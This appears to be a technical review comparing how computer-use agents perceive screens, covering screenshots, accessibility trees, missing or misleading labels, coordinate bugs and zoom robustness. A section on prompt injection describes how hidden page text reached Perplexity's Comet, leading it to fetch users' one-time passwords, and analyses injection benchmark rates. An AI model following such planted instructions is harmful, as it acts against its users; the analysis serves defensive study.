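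Success can therefore differ by about five points between two formats of the same tree, more than half the difference between screenshots and the original tree. The gap between formats may be smaller on unfamiliar software, because the researchers wrote their rules after studying 145 screens from the benchmark's applications, although they kept those screens separate from the test tasks.

The channel mattered much more for some tasks than for others. In the email program Thunderbird, the agent completed none of 15 tasks with screenshots, four with the original tree and seven with the restructured one. It completed 10.8% of the 93 tasks that involved several applications, whichever format it received. The failures on those tasks presumably had other causes, such as poor planning or the 15-step limit.

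### Giving structure to a model that already reads screenshots well

Chen and colleagues also warned about the opposite mismatch, in which a model trained on screenshots fails to use structure when it's available. The closest example in the table is Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which did better than any other model on ScienceBoard's screenshots. Sun and colleagues attribute this to its skill with graphical interfaces.

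Qwen2.5-VL-72B's percentages correspond to 22 tasks completed with screenshots and 20 with the tree added. A difference of two tasks could easily be chance. But GPT-5 went from 15 tasks to 42 with the same addition, so Qwen2.5-VL-72B seems to have missed a large potential benefit. It completed only eight tasks with the tree alone and eight with set-of-marks.

On EntWorld, the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-32B did much better with the tree than with screenshots before any training on the benchmark's tasks, so training on screenshots is not clearly to blame. The difference between the models' results could come from their size, the software or the way each harness wrote out the tree.

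A clearer test would use a model built for screenshots, such as UI-TARS, which doesn't need an accessibility tree. Sun and colleagues ran UI-TARS-1.5-7B on screenshots only. Its scores in the six subject areas average 5.5%, but the paper's overall column lists 2.7% and seems to have swapped its result with another model's. Mo and colleagues report 34.5% for the larger UI-TARS-72B, apparently with both screenshots and a tree, but they don't include it in their comparison of channels. Neither study shows how adding a tree affects UI-TARS's scores.

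Pairing a general model with a specialised one helps explain why the accessibility tree is so useful to some models. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o plan from screenshots while a second model located the controls, a task known as grounding. Across four subject areas, GPT-4o completed an average of 0.8% of tasks on its own, 6.4% with UI-TARS-72B and 20.4% with GUI-Actor-7B. With the tree and the screenshot but no second model, it averaged 16.6% in the same areas. A good enough grounding model therefore helped GPT-4o at least as much as the tree did, which suggests that the tree had mainly been making up for poor grounding.

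Li and colleagues found something similar with Agent S3, a framework that uses UI-TARS-1.5-7B to locate controls. On screenshots, it raised Qwen3-VL-Plus's success rate from 0.6% to 7.2%, a larger gain than the tree gave, while Gemini 3 Flash stayed at 17.1%. The framework also breaks tasks into smaller parts, so better locating of controls may not account for all of the gain. Still, a model that can already find controls probably benefits less from this help.

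Set-of-marks had less consistent effects. The numbered boxes helped GPT-4o slightly on ScienceBoard, but Gemini 3 Flash did worse with them on WindowsWorld. Sun and colleagues suspect that the boxes add clutter to screens that are already full, such as a star map with hundreds of objects. The boxes can also slow an agent down. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 19 seconds per step with plain screenshots and 44 seconds with the boxes.

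Extra input can be unhelpful even when accurate clicking matters less. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that judge whether another agent has completed a task, letting them inspect the finished desktop through the tree, a screenshot or both. Using both worked best for spreadsheets, but a screenshot alone was best for word-processing documents. For presentations, the tree alone did about as well as both together.

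Shi and colleagues suggest that the extra material can distract a model by adding noise and repetition. That is plausible, but the word-processing result comes from only 24 recorded runs, and judging finished work is a different task from doing it.

### What changes along with the channel

None of these comparisons changes only the observation. The length of the input usually changes too. In EntWorld, even a tree reduced to its outermost elements can run to tens of thousands of tokens. Input that long makes each step slower and more expensive, and it may leave less room for the agent's record of what it has done. A poor result with a long tree could mean either that the agent can't use trees or that it could have used a shorter one.

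The instructions also have to change, since the agent needs to know what it's looking at and how to act on it. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark covering desktops, phones and the web, tells its Android agent to aim for the centre of a control and avoid its edge. That advice is useful for an agent working from a screenshot but largely pointless for one that names elements. If researchers put more work into the instructions for one channel, any gain from those instructions will look like an advantage of the channel itself.

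Studies that give the model a tree also differ in how the agent acts. Li and colleagues used coordinate actions on every channel, including those with a tree, while EntWorld let the agent name an element. A tree could help more when the agent can name elements, even if both trees contained the same information.

Step limits also affect the size of the gap. Takeshita and colleagues allowed 15 steps, so an agent that missed a button several times could fail a task it would have finished with more steps. A higher limit might therefore bring the screenshot score closer to the tree score.

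Many of the clearest gaps come from small or older models. Qwen3-VL-32B completed 7.0% of its OSWorld tasks with screenshots. In August 2026, Claude Fable 5 completed 86.0% of OSWorld-Verified, the version with officially checked results, without the accessibility tree, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026). The comparison is unfair because Claude had 100 steps per task and Qwen had 15, but a developer using a current frontier model shouldn't expect its gap to resemble the smaller model's.

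### Frontier models on screenshots alone

Several developers now report scores above human level on OSWorld-Verified, as *cua-speedrun* notes. The more informative recent test is that of Shen and colleagues, who gave every model screenshots only. It has 48 tasks on each of six platforms. Another 12 tasks involve moving work between a desktop and an Android phone, which the agent sees and controls through a window on the desktop. Success rates are in percent:

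| Platform | People | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 74.6 | 85.4 | 89.6 | 95.8 |
| Web | 76.9 | 70.8 | 87.5 | 81.3 |
| Android | 72.6 | 81.3 | 77.1 | 66.7 |
| Windows | 78.4 | 62.5 | 66.7 | 58.3 |
| macOS | 79.8 | 54.2 | 50.0 | 39.6 |
| iOS | 75.2 | 41.7 | 33.3 | 18.8 |
| Desktop and phone together | 83.3 | 83.3 | 58.3 | 50.0 |
| All 300 tasks | 76.5 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 59.7 |

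All three models did better than people on Linux, so working from pixels is no longer a general barrier for the best models. They did much worse on iOS and macOS. Clicking a neighbouring control was among the most frequent errors, but so were losing track of information and failing to save the finished work, and an accessibility tree wouldn't necessarily fix the last two. The 12 combined tasks most resemble a remote desktop, because the agent sees the phone as a picture inside a window. Claude Opus 5.5 completed ten, but with so few tasks its lead over the other models is uncertain.

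Agents still struggle more with longer tasks. Tasks in *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) take agents more than 250 steps on average, compared with fewer than 30 in the original benchmark. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours each, according to Epoch AI. The agents work from screenshots, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* page.

*OSWorld 2.0* reports the share of tasks completed in full and a partial score, which gives credit for each checkpoint reached. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 20.6% of the tasks, with a partial score of 54.8%, in the benchmark developers' runs, as listed by Steel.dev. The newer Claude Opus 5 completed 44.3%, with a partial score of 77.7%, on Snorkel AI's leaderboard for the benchmark. OpenAI reports a partial score of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, but on a subset of the benchmark that runs offline, so this score can't be compared directly with the Claude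 scores.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives the latest figures, which are partial scores on the offline set of OSWorld 2.1: 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, 87.2% for Claude Opus 5.5, 81.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 79.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The table doesn't include GPT-6.2 Astra or show which observation channel each model used, so readers can't treat these scores as screenshot results without checking the set-up.

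None of these results shows how much a current frontier model's success changes with the channel, because none compares the model's screenshot score with its score on the same tasks using a tree. Shen and colleagues' software can supply a tree alone or with a screenshot, but all their published results use screenshots. The closest paired result is from Bedi and colleagues' hospital test, which used the older Claude Opus 4.6.

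The screenshot scores limit how much a tree could help. Gemini 4 Argon completes 95.8% of the Linux tasks from screenshots, so a tree could add at most 4.2 points there. It completes only 18.8% of the iOS tasks, so a tree could add up to 81.2 points, or none if the failures have other causes.

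## What if the page structure is incomplete, wrong or hostile?

Most models in those comparisons did better when they received an accessibility tree, but the trees came from software that researchers had picked for a benchmark. On other software, the tree may leave out controls, give them the wrong names or include text that an attacker has planted. Suppose the payroll page now has a tick and a cross in each row, for approving and rejecting a payment, and the developer forgot to name them. Lindgren's row might then look like this in the tree:

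```
row "Lindgren  3,905"
  button [17]
  button [18]
```

A screenshot shows which button is the tick, but an agent that reads only the tree has to guess whether `click [17]` pays Lindgren or rejects the payment. Its observations have the same format as in training but lack names it learned to rely on. Training and deployment observations can therefore be mismatched even when both come from an "accessibility tree".

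### How often the names are missing

*Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) counts missing descriptions in two collections of Android screens that researchers use to build and test agents. Rico, from 2017, has 66,261 screens from more than 9,300 free apps. AndroidControl, from 2024, is the collection Xu and Wang used to try their parser on real apps. The count includes about half of it, or 49,822 screens. The screens from both collections contain 17,373,614 elements in total.

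Most elements don't need a description. A button that shows the word "Save" already has a name, and a container that only arranges other elements has no use for one. Under the study's rule, an element needs a description if it shows no text and is either an image or something the user can operate. That leaves about two million elements. The table gives the share of them that have a description:

| Elements that need a description | Rico | AndroidControl |
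|---|---|---|
| All | 17.74% | 57.27% |
| Buttons | 45.28% | 72.26% |
| Images | 9.62% | 58.42% |
| Inputs, such as text fields and switches | 2.20% | 27.21% |
| Tappable graphics (also counted above) | 33.20% | 62.75% |

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich warn against concluding that developers became much better at describing controls between 2017 and 2024, because the collections also differ in their apps, capture methods and Android versions. Rico came from a broad crawl, while AndroidControl covers 833 apps that were chosen for demonstrating tasks and are probably better maintained. Even so, the share of these elements that have descriptions can be more than three times as large in one dataset of trees as in another.

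The descriptions that exist aren't always useful. In Rico, 10.25% were uninformative, such as "image" or a bare number, compared with 1.95% in AndroidControl.

Inputs had the lowest coverage in both collections, which is a problem for an agent that fills in forms. Some text fields have a hint, the grey prompt inside an empty box, that can serve as a name. Counting hints as names raises input coverage in AndroidControl to only 30.99%.

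A missing description isn't always a problem, though. Some of the images are decorative, and the tree can't show which. An agent may also infer what a control does from its surroundings, such as a switch beside the words "Dark mode". The 42.7% of AndroidControl elements that lack a description is therefore an upper limit on the share that need one, and the share that would confuse an agent is probably smaller still.

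Developers can't predict the quality of an app's tree from its user rating. In Rico, coverage was 19.38% in apps rated below 3.5 and 17.61% in apps rated above 4.5. Testing an agent on unfamiliar apps may not show whether it can handle less complete trees either. AndroidControl has separate test sets for familiar material, unseen apps, unseen tasks and unseen categories, but coverage is between 54.8% and 56.3% in all four.

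### The icons people tap in demonstrations

AndroidControl records where people tapped while demonstrating each task. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched 26,205 taps to elements and compared them with the other elements on the same screens. Among tappable graphics with no text, 70.0% of the tapped ones had a description, compared with 61.0% of the others. About 5.5 points of this 9.0-point gap arose because people tapped more often on screens whose icons were well described. The other 3.5 points arose because people tended to choose described icons over undescribed ones on the same screen.

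An agent tested on these demonstrations therefore gets slightly easier targets than it would if the benchmark picked icons at random. The effect on its score is probably small. Suppose an agent taps the right icon 95% of the time when the icon has a description and 60% of the time when it doesn't. It would score 84.5% on the demonstrated icons and 81.3% on the rest. The benchmark inflates an agent's score by 9 points multiplied by the difference between its two accuracies, so by at most 9 points.

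It may not count as inflation, because the study can't show whether agents in real use will need the icons that nobody tapped, some of which hardly anyone may need. The direction also depends on which elements one counts. Among all elements that need a description, the tapped ones had one slightly less often than the others (54.1% against 56.9%). That comparison is less informative, because it compares controls that people operate with a group made up mostly of images that do nothing.

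Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest that benchmarks report success separately for targets with and without a description. For the invented agent, separate reporting would show the drop from 95% to 60%, which matters much more than the three points of inflation.

### Where the tree ends

A missing name is a fairly mild defect, because the tree still lists the control. In other cases, the tree doesn't identify the control as something to press. web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites*, a guide from Google, gives the example of a generic page element that a developer has styled and coded to work as a button. People see a button, but the page's structure may show only a plain box. A good parser, such as Lu and colleagues', can recover some of these buttons.

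A parser of that kind can't help with a canvas, which is an area of the page that a program paints directly. In *Building Browser Agents* (2025), Vardanyan, the founder of a company that makes a browser agent, names Google Sheets, Figma and Canva as sites that rely mainly on canvases. The individual controls painted on a canvas don't appear in the DOM or the accessibility tree, so an agent that has learned only element-ID actions can't select them, while one that can use coordinates still can.

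Vardanyan also describes problems on ordinary pages. Well-known form builders have unlabelled buttons that open date pickers. Some sites put a field's help text at the end of the page's code, with nothing to connect it to the field. If the tree doesn't show which elements are in front, the agent may click a button behind an open dialog, much as Qwen3-VL-32B did on the flight-booking page. These are one operator's observations and come without counts, so they don't show how often the problems occur.

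The same operator still prefers a combination of trees and screenshots to screenshots alone. A good tree is extremely compact. One field for entering a weight took more than 100 lines of HTML but only two lines in the accessibility tree. Screenshots also have weak spots, such as calendars with 24-pixel squares for each day.

Older desktop business software can also have the canvas problem. Standard buttons and menus usually expose their roles and names without extra work from the programmer, but if a program draws its own controls, the programmer has to write code to expose that information. Without that code, the tree may contain little besides the window. Mo and colleagues observed that business programs often have incomplete trees, which fits this explanation, although they didn't measure how much was missing.

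On a remote desktop, the agent can't read even a carefully written program's tree, because the tree stays on the remote machine. Set-of-marks also fails if the harness takes its boxes from the local tree. The agent gets only pixels unless someone adds a screen parser or installs software on the remote machine.

The benchmarks discussed so far offer little evidence about this case. The closest evidence comes from Shen and colleagues' 12 tasks that combined a desktop with a phone shown in a window. The agents never received the phone's own tree, so the results can't show how much they lost by seeing only a picture. The tasks also didn't test a slow or heavily compressed connection.

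### A label that misleads

A tree can also be complete and wrong. *How AI Agents Use Websites, Where They Fail, and What to Fix* (Zecchini, 2026) describes a test page on which two buttons had deliberately misleading ARIA labels, which are names that developers write for screen readers and that don't appear on the screen. When asked to save a document, one agent clicked Cancel first in all 25 runs.

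The agent was almost certainly using the page's structure, because it couldn't have read the misleading labels from a screenshot alone. Chance is a poor explanation for such a consistent result. If the runs were independent, the agent's true error rate on that page was probably at least 86%, the lower end of a 95% interval. But the researchers planted the labels, so the test can't measure how common misleading labels are on real websites.

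Zecchini works for MERJ, a consultancy, and the article introduces the company's own method of monitoring agents, so MERJ benefits if these failures seem important. The article is still fairly cautious about them. The research began in November 2025, and Zecchini warns that a newer model may pass a test that an earlier one failed, or fail in a new way.

The more lasting problem may be that nobody notices. A person who can't save a document might complain, but an agent often tries something else or gives up without explaining why. Zecchini points out that an agent retrying a form eleven times may appear in the site's statistics as one persistent visitor.

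Browser makers and AI companies now encourage website owners to improve their labels. According to Chrome for Developers' *Accessibility for agents*, missing labels can stop an agent from completing a task, just as they can stop a person with a visual disability. OpenAI gives similar advice for Atlas, which Roselli (2025) criticizes in *OpenAI, ARIA, and SEO: Making the Web Worse*. Developers might start writing labels for agents instead of for people who use screen readers. They might fill the labels with sales phrases or forget to update them when a button changes, and sighted visitors wouldn't notice.

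A website owner also can't be sure which channel a visiting agent uses. OpenAI says Atlas uses ARIA labels. But when Vardanyan tested it in October 2025, it behaved like an agent working from screenshots and sometimes spent several minutes trying to pick a date. OpenAI and Vardanyan could both be right if Atlas uses more than one channel.

### Government websites in 166 countries

If trees are this uneven on real websites, agents that read page structure might do badly there. *RADAR*, a World Bank study (Jordan, Peixoto and Ramos-Maqueda, 2026), offers a rough test. It sent agents to find out how to get a birth certificate from the government of each of 166 countries, and the agents stopped wherever a site asked for a login. Some agents read the page's DOM and others worked from screenshots. Each attempt received a score from 0 to 10 for how easily the agent could find and reach the service.

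The two channels performed about equally overall. The DOM agents scored higher in 83 countries, the screenshot agents scored higher in 82, and they tied in one. Their average scores differed by 0.06 points.

The two channels' scores differ much more within individual countries than on average. Estonia scored 9.07 with the DOM, and its other published scores imply about 6.7 with screenshots. New Zealand, Nigeria and Kyrgyzstan also did much better with the DOM, while Israel, Cambodia, Bahrain and Peru did much better with screenshots. A developer who read only the averages might treat the two channels as interchangeable and lose more than two points by choosing screenshots for Estonia.

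Jordan and colleagues report that DOM agents struggled with unusual markup and with pages that scripts assemble after loading, while screenshot agents struggled with low contrast, ambiguous layouts and buttons that looked usable but were broken. The researchers suspect that newer, script-heavy portals are harder for agents, but they didn't measure how the portals were built.

The study is a weak basis for a precise comparison of channels:

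- The agents scored their own attempts, although another model audited the logs and corrected clear errors.
- The DOM average comes from four models and the screenshot average from three of them, running in a different harness.
- The screenshot models often disagreed about which countries were easy. The correlations between their scores were only 0.24 to 0.46, so some of the gap in any one country is probably noise.
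- The task needed no filling in of long forms. Following links to the right page takes less precise clicking, which may be why screenshots kept up here but trailed trees in most of the benchmarks.

### Malicious text that only one channel contains

The defects so far are mostly accidents. In a *prompt injection*, an attacker puts instructions into content the agent will read, such as a review or an email, hoping the model will follow them instead of the user's request. The attack can work only if the observation channel passes the text to the model.

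Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Web*, explain that an agent's way of viewing a page determines which attacks can reach it. An agent that reads only the DOM may miss words inside an image, while one that uses screenshots can read them. An agent that uses both is more capable but open to attacks through either. In general terms, the channels differ like this:

| Where the text is | Screenshot | Accessibility tree | Raw HTML |
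|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary visible text | Yes, once in view | Yes | Yes |
| Text hidden from people by styling | No | Sometimes | Yes |
| The hidden label of a control | No | Yes | Yes |
| A comment in the page's code | No | No | Yes |
| Words inside a picture | Yes | Not usually | Not usually |

Attacks with hidden text have worked on a real product. Vardanyan describes how researchers at Brave, a browser company, placed instructions where users of Perplexity's Comet browser couldn't see them. When the user asked for a summary of the page, Comet took actions on other sites, including fetching one-time passwords from the user's email. An agent given only screenshots wouldn't have received the hidden text, but it might have been vulnerable to instructions in an advertisement's image.

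A parser can remove some hidden text as a side effect. Lu and colleagues designed theirs to make pages shorter and simpler, not safer, but it drops elements that the page's styling hides and discards most attributes. A developer who replaced it with raw HTML to give the agent more information could remove a protection without knowing it existed.

### Do security tests carry over?

An attack's chance of success is the product of two probabilities:

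$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{text reaches the model}) \times P(\text{agent follows it} \mid \text{text reaches the model})$$

Switching from screenshots to a tree can raise the probability that hidden text reaches the agent from 0 to 1. A perfect record on screenshots is then no evidence of how the agent would respond to hidden text in a tree. Ordinary visible text is likely to reach the agent through either channel, but it is uncertain whether a model is as easily persuaded by words in a picture as by the same words in a list.

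Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, included a small comparison of channels. Their benchmark uses copies of six popular websites and 630 combinations of a task and an injected text. An attack succeeds if the agent clicks a planted button or link. Across six models, 25% of attacks succeeded, from 13% against GPT-5 to 43% against DeepSeek-R1. The main tests used only the accessibility tree. To justify that choice, the researchers ran one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on the copy of Google Calendar with and without screenshots:

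| Observation | Runs | Attacks that succeeded | User's tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | 104 | 9 (8.7%) | 13 (12.5%) |
| Tree and screenshot | 105 | 11 (10.5%) | 9 (8.6%) |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but a test this small can miss a large effect. The attack rates differ by 1.8 points, with an approximate 95% interval from 6 points lower to 10 points higher. The results are therefore compatible with screenshots doubling the attack rate or cutting it to less than 3%. An 80% chance of detecting a doubling would require about 230 runs in each condition. The interval is also probably too narrow, because the roughly 105 runs seem to be 35 injected texts on each of three tasks, and runs that share a text or a task aren't fully independent.

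A more basic limit of the design is that both conditions included the tree, so the model always received the injected text as text. The comparison tests whether adding a picture makes a difference, but it can't show whether results from a tree apply to an agent that has only screenshots. Korgul and colleagues say they also tried each channel alone and noticed very small differences, but the appendix gives figures for only these two conditions.

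The benchmark's paper argues that the tree is the cautious choice for a security test because injected text always appears in it exactly as written. That is reasonable for text that an attacker types into a review or an email, since a screenshot might cut some of it off. The argument doesn't hold for text inside images, which the benchmark leaves out. An agent tested only on trees could look safe from attacks that use such text, then become vulnerable once a developer gave it screenshots.

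Attack rates may also not carry over because they can depend on the type of control an injection uses. In a controlled test on the copy of Gmail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell for 46% of injections that used a button but only 6% of those that used a link. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell for 66% and 9%, respectively. In a tree, each control has a role that identifies it as a button or a link. In a screenshot, the agent has to judge this from shape and colour, so the gap between buttons and links could be larger or smaller. Newer models may respond differently to both kinds of injection.

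Even when a planted button fools a screenshot agent, the attack succeeds only if the agent clicks the button accurately. If the agent often misses, some attacks will fail because of the same misclicks that make it fail at ordinary tasks, and a test that counts only successful clicks will make it look resistant. The attack success rate could then rise when a developer switches to element IDs or improves the agent's grounding, even though the model is no easier to fool than before.

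## Can one screenshot setup differ from another enough to cause failures?

A developer can avoid labels that are missing or misleading by using only screenshots in both training and deployment, but two screenshot setups can still differ enough to cause failures. If the harness applies the wrong scale to the model's coordinates, most clicks miss. Other differences have smaller effects. In one experiment, shrinking web pages to 70% of their normal size lowered three small models' accuracy by 3 to 8 points. An agent that gets a screenshot only every few seconds misses anything that appears and disappears in between.

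### Settings that change the picture

Two screenshots of the same page can differ in several ways:

- Resolution is the number of pixels the display has. A higher-resolution display usually fits more on the screen, so each control takes up a smaller share of it.
- Downscaling shrinks the image before the model receives it, which saves tokens but loses detail. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* (2026) gives the example of a 16-pixel checkbox on a 3840 × 2160 display, which is only about 5 pixels wide in a 1280 × 720 image.
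- Zoom and display scaling make everything larger or smaller on the same display. *RealGUINoise* (2026), a benchmark of agents' robustness, imitates them by shrinking an app's text and controls.
- The theme sets colours, fonts and button styles. Dark mode is a familiar example.
- The capture area can be the whole desktop or only the browser's viewport, the part of the window that shows the page. A viewport capture leaves out the tabs and the address bar. According to Anthropic, it can also leave out some drop-down menus, so the agent seems to be failing when it simply can't see the options.
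- Capture timing depends on the harness, which may take a screenshot after every action, after a group of actions, or only when the page has finished loading.

In May 2026, Anthropic recommended 1280 × 720 screenshots for most of its models, partly because their training included that size. Developers rarely disclose even this much about their training screenshots. An earlier version of Google's guide recommended 1440 × 900 and warned that other sizes might give worse results. Neither company published figures showing how much worse the results are at other sizes.

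OpenAI recommends keeping screenshots at full resolution, up to 10.24 million pixels, because this improves click accuracy. However, *DiMo-GUI* (2025) found that accuracy fell significantly as screenshot resolution rose. These can both be right because OpenAI's advice is about shrinking screenshots of a given screen, while *DiMo-GUI* compared different screens, and those with more pixels probably have smaller targets. A developer who can choose the display should therefore probably pick a modest resolution and send the screenshots without shrinking them.

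### What do the numbers in a click mean?

A harness needs three pieces of information to use a coordinate. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* (2026) calls them the *frame* (the image the numbers refer to), the *scale* (pixels, or a range such as 0 to 1000), and the *format* (how the model writes the point).

According to Anthropic, Claude gives coordinates in pixels of the screenshot that the harness sent. Google's tool uses a scale from 0 to 999 whatever the image's size. The convention can also change within one family of models. *LookAnything* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL uses pixels while Qwen3-VL uses a scale from 0 to 1000, and that models built on either one keep its convention. A developer who upgrades from Qwen2.5-VL to Qwen3-VL therefore has to change the harness too.

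Suppose the developer forgets. The screen is 1280 pixels wide and 800 high, and the target is at (960, 200). That is 75% of the way across and 25% of the way down, so the new model correctly answers (750, 250). The harness should convert this back to pixels:

$$x = \frac{750}{1000} \times 1280 = 960, \qquad y = \frac{250}{1000} \times 800 = 200$$

If it treats the answer as pixels instead, it clicks at (750, 250), which is 210 pixels too far left and 50 pixels too low.

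The error grows with distance from the top left corner. For a menu at (30, 20), the harness clicks at (23, 25) and probably still hits it, so a quick test on that menu would miss the bug. For a target in the bottom fifth of the screen, the click falls below the bottom edge of the display, so the harness can at least report an error.

Resizing causes a similar problem even when the model and the harness both use pixels. Suppose the harness shrinks each screenshot from 2560 × 1440 to 1280 × 720. A button at (1400, 900) on the display then appears at (700, 450) in the image. The model answers (700, 450), and the harness has to double both numbers. If it doesn't, it clicks 700 pixels too far left and 450 pixels too high. Apple's Retina displays can cause the opposite error, because the screenshot has twice as many pixels in each direction as the mouse coordinate system has units. The harness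 then has to halve the model's answers or shrink the screenshot before sending it to the model.

With Claude's earlier computer use tool, Anthropic's servers silently shrank any image above a size limit, so the model saw a different image from the one the developer had described. Anthropic calls this the main cause of missed clicks at high resolutions. Some models at the time had a limit of about 1.15 million pixels, so even a 1920 × 1080 screenshot was too large for them. The current tool rejects oversized images instead, so developers can see the problem.

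Qwen3-VL can cause a subtler error. According to *CutVerse* (2026), a benchmark of media-editing tasks, the model can also answer in pixels of a resized image whose sides are multiples of 32. A 1280 × 800 screenshot already fits this rule, but a 1280 × 720 screenshot is resized to a height of 704 or 736. If the harness doesn't convert the coordinates back to screenshot pixels, clicks near the bottom of the screen miss by up to 16 pixels, half the height of a button on the payroll page.

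Differences in capture area can also cause failures. Suppose the harness captures only the browser's viewport but moves the mouse in desktop coordinates, and a bar 48 pixels high sits above the page. The model correctly places the button for approving Lindgren's payment at (412, 633) in the image. The harness clicks at (412, 633) on the desktop, which is 48 pixels too high on the page, and the agent approves Okafor's payment instead.

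A developer can fix all of these errors with a line or two of code and no training if the model always uses the same coordinate convention, but some models don't. *Why VLMs Miss Small Objects, and When Zooming In Is Safe* reports that when Gemini 4 was asked for pixel coordinates, 14 of its 94 answers for whole images contained numbers above 1000, which could only be pixels. Most of the other answers used the scale from 0 to 1000. This mixing may not happen in Google's computer use tool. Orgo, a company that hosts computers for agents, says in its guide *Gemini computer use* that Gemini 4 models answer on the 0 to 999 scale there.

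A model can also score very low because it hasn't found the right place, rather than because its coordinates were read under the wrong convention. *Think Before You Locate* (2026) scored Qwen3.5 models' answers to questions about medical images twice, reading the same coordinates once as pixels and once on a 0 to 1000 scale. In one run, the smallest model failed to find the correct regions under either reading, with average overlaps of 4.52% and 4.55%.

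### The same web pages at 70% zoom

Even when the arithmetic is right, a model may locate controls less accurately in an unfamiliar kind of screenshot. Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested this in *GUI-Perturbed* with 390 steps from Mind2Web's saved web pages. They used four versions of each page: the original, one at 70% zoom, one with smaller text, and one with a random visual style and shuffled buttons. They checked every version by hand and kept a step only if its target was correct and unambiguous in all four.

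The model received one screenshot and one instruction, and it had to click inside the target. There were no earlier steps, so earlier mistakes couldn't have caused a failure.

The three models share an architecture and starting weights. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general model. UI-TARS-1.5-7B had further training on graphical interfaces. GTA1-7B started from UI-TARS and added reinforcement learning that rewarded accurate clicks.

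Each model also received two kinds of instruction. A *direct* instruction names the target, such as "Click on 'Submit' button". A *relational* instruction describes where it is, such as "Click on the button above 'Email'". The table shows the percentage of clicks that hit the target:

| Model | Direct, normal size | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, normal size | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
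| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 | 83.6 | 45.0 | 40.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0 | 84.9 | 35.0 | 29.6 |
| GTA1-7B | 92.8 | 89.2 | 65.8 | 57.8 |

Zoom lowered accuracy by 3.3 to 7.9 points, and every drop except the smallest was statistically significant. The page and the instruction stayed the same and only the screenshot changed, so the drops are an effect of the observation channel.

Relational instructions lowered accuracy much more, by 27.1 points for GTA1, 41.9 for Qwen2.5-VL and 56.0 for UI-TARS. The screenshot was identical and only the wording changed, so this isn't a channel effect, and the 56-point drop isn't evidence of fragile vision.

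The relational result does matter for a move from trees to screenshots. An agent working from a screenshot has to tell the payroll page's three "Approve" buttons apart by their position relative to the names, and these models lacked that skill.

The reason zooming out hurts performance is less clear. Wang and colleagues think the models had memorised where things usually are at a fixed scale. They saw some models click where the target would have been at normal size, but don't report how often. Smaller targets could also explain much of the drop, because an 80 × 32 button shrinks to about 56 × 22, half its original area. Testing the models at 130% zoom would help separate the explanations, since the targets would move but become larger.

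All three models are small, and the test covers only web pages. Current frontier models might lose less.

### A small average change can hide many changed clicks

Average accuracy can stay almost the same while many individual clicks change. Let $b$ be the number of clicks that were right on the original page and wrong on the altered one, and $c$ the number that went from wrong to right. With $n$ comparisons,

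$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{b + c}{n}, \qquad \text{net loss} = \frac{b - c}{n}$$

The next table adds up the results for all three models, both kinds of instruction, and runs with and without written reasoning, which gives 4,680 comparisons for each change:

| Change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Flip rate | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 15.5% | 5.2 points |
| New style and button order | 378 | 320 | 14.9% | 1.2 points |
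| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 10.7% | 0.7 points |

The new styles changed almost as many outcomes as the zoom did, but the gains nearly cancelled the losses, so the average understates their effect. Nearly 12% of the clicks that had been right became wrong. If a company uses an agent for the same five forms every day, improvements on other forms don't make up for failures on those five.

Some of these flips may be random. The paper's two evaluations of the unmodified UI-TARS model gave slightly different results, so the model doesn't seem to behave identically every time. A better estimate would subtract the flips that occur when a model gets the same screenshot twice. The style test is also an imperfect test of themes such as dark mode, because it moved buttons as well as restyling them, and some of its pages don't look like ones a real company would publish.

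### Does training on altered pages help?

Domain randomisation, which also inspired Xu and Wang's noisy text practice, suggests training the model on many versions of each page.

Wang and colleagues tried this on UI-TARS-1.5-7B with *low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, which freezes the model's weights and trains a small number of extra ones. Here the extra weights amounted to 0.042% of the total. The accuracy figures average direct and relational instructions:

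| Extra training | Accuracy at normal size | Points lost to zoom, direct | Points lost to zoom, relational |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.3% | 5.6 | 5.4 |
| 6,500 examples from altered pages | 63.1% | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| About 25,000 examples, mostly altered, one pass | 62.9% | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| The same, three passes | 61.4% | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 25,000 examples from existing datasets | 62.9% | 5.8 | 5.4 |

None of the training helped. Most of the averages fell by less than half a point, but the longest training lowered some scores more, including accuracy on zoomed pages with direct instructions, which fell from 85.3% to 77.2%.

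The researchers conclude that adding more data made the harm worse. Repetition may matter at least as much, since one pass over the larger set did about as well in the table as training on the smaller one. The examples from existing datasets didn't help either, so the artificial look of the altered pages is probably not the main problem.

This is strong evidence against this particular recipe. Some of the altered training pages were at 70% zoom, the same level as in the test, yet the performance loss from zoom didn't shrink.

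It is much weaker evidence against domain randomisation, which would vary the zoom widely, while this attempt used a single level. It also adjusted only a tiny fraction of the weights in a model that had already trained on about 50 billion tokens of interface data, whereas Tobin and colleagues' object detector learned its task from randomised images. Training all of the weights, or using reinforcement learning, might work better. Wang and colleagues say they haven't shown that training can't fix these failures.

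### What the agent misses between screenshots

A screenshot shows one instant. Agents typically get one every 3 to 5 seconds and no sound, according to *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026). If a notification stays up for 2 seconds and the harness captures the screen every 4 seconds, the agent has about a 50% chance of seeing it.

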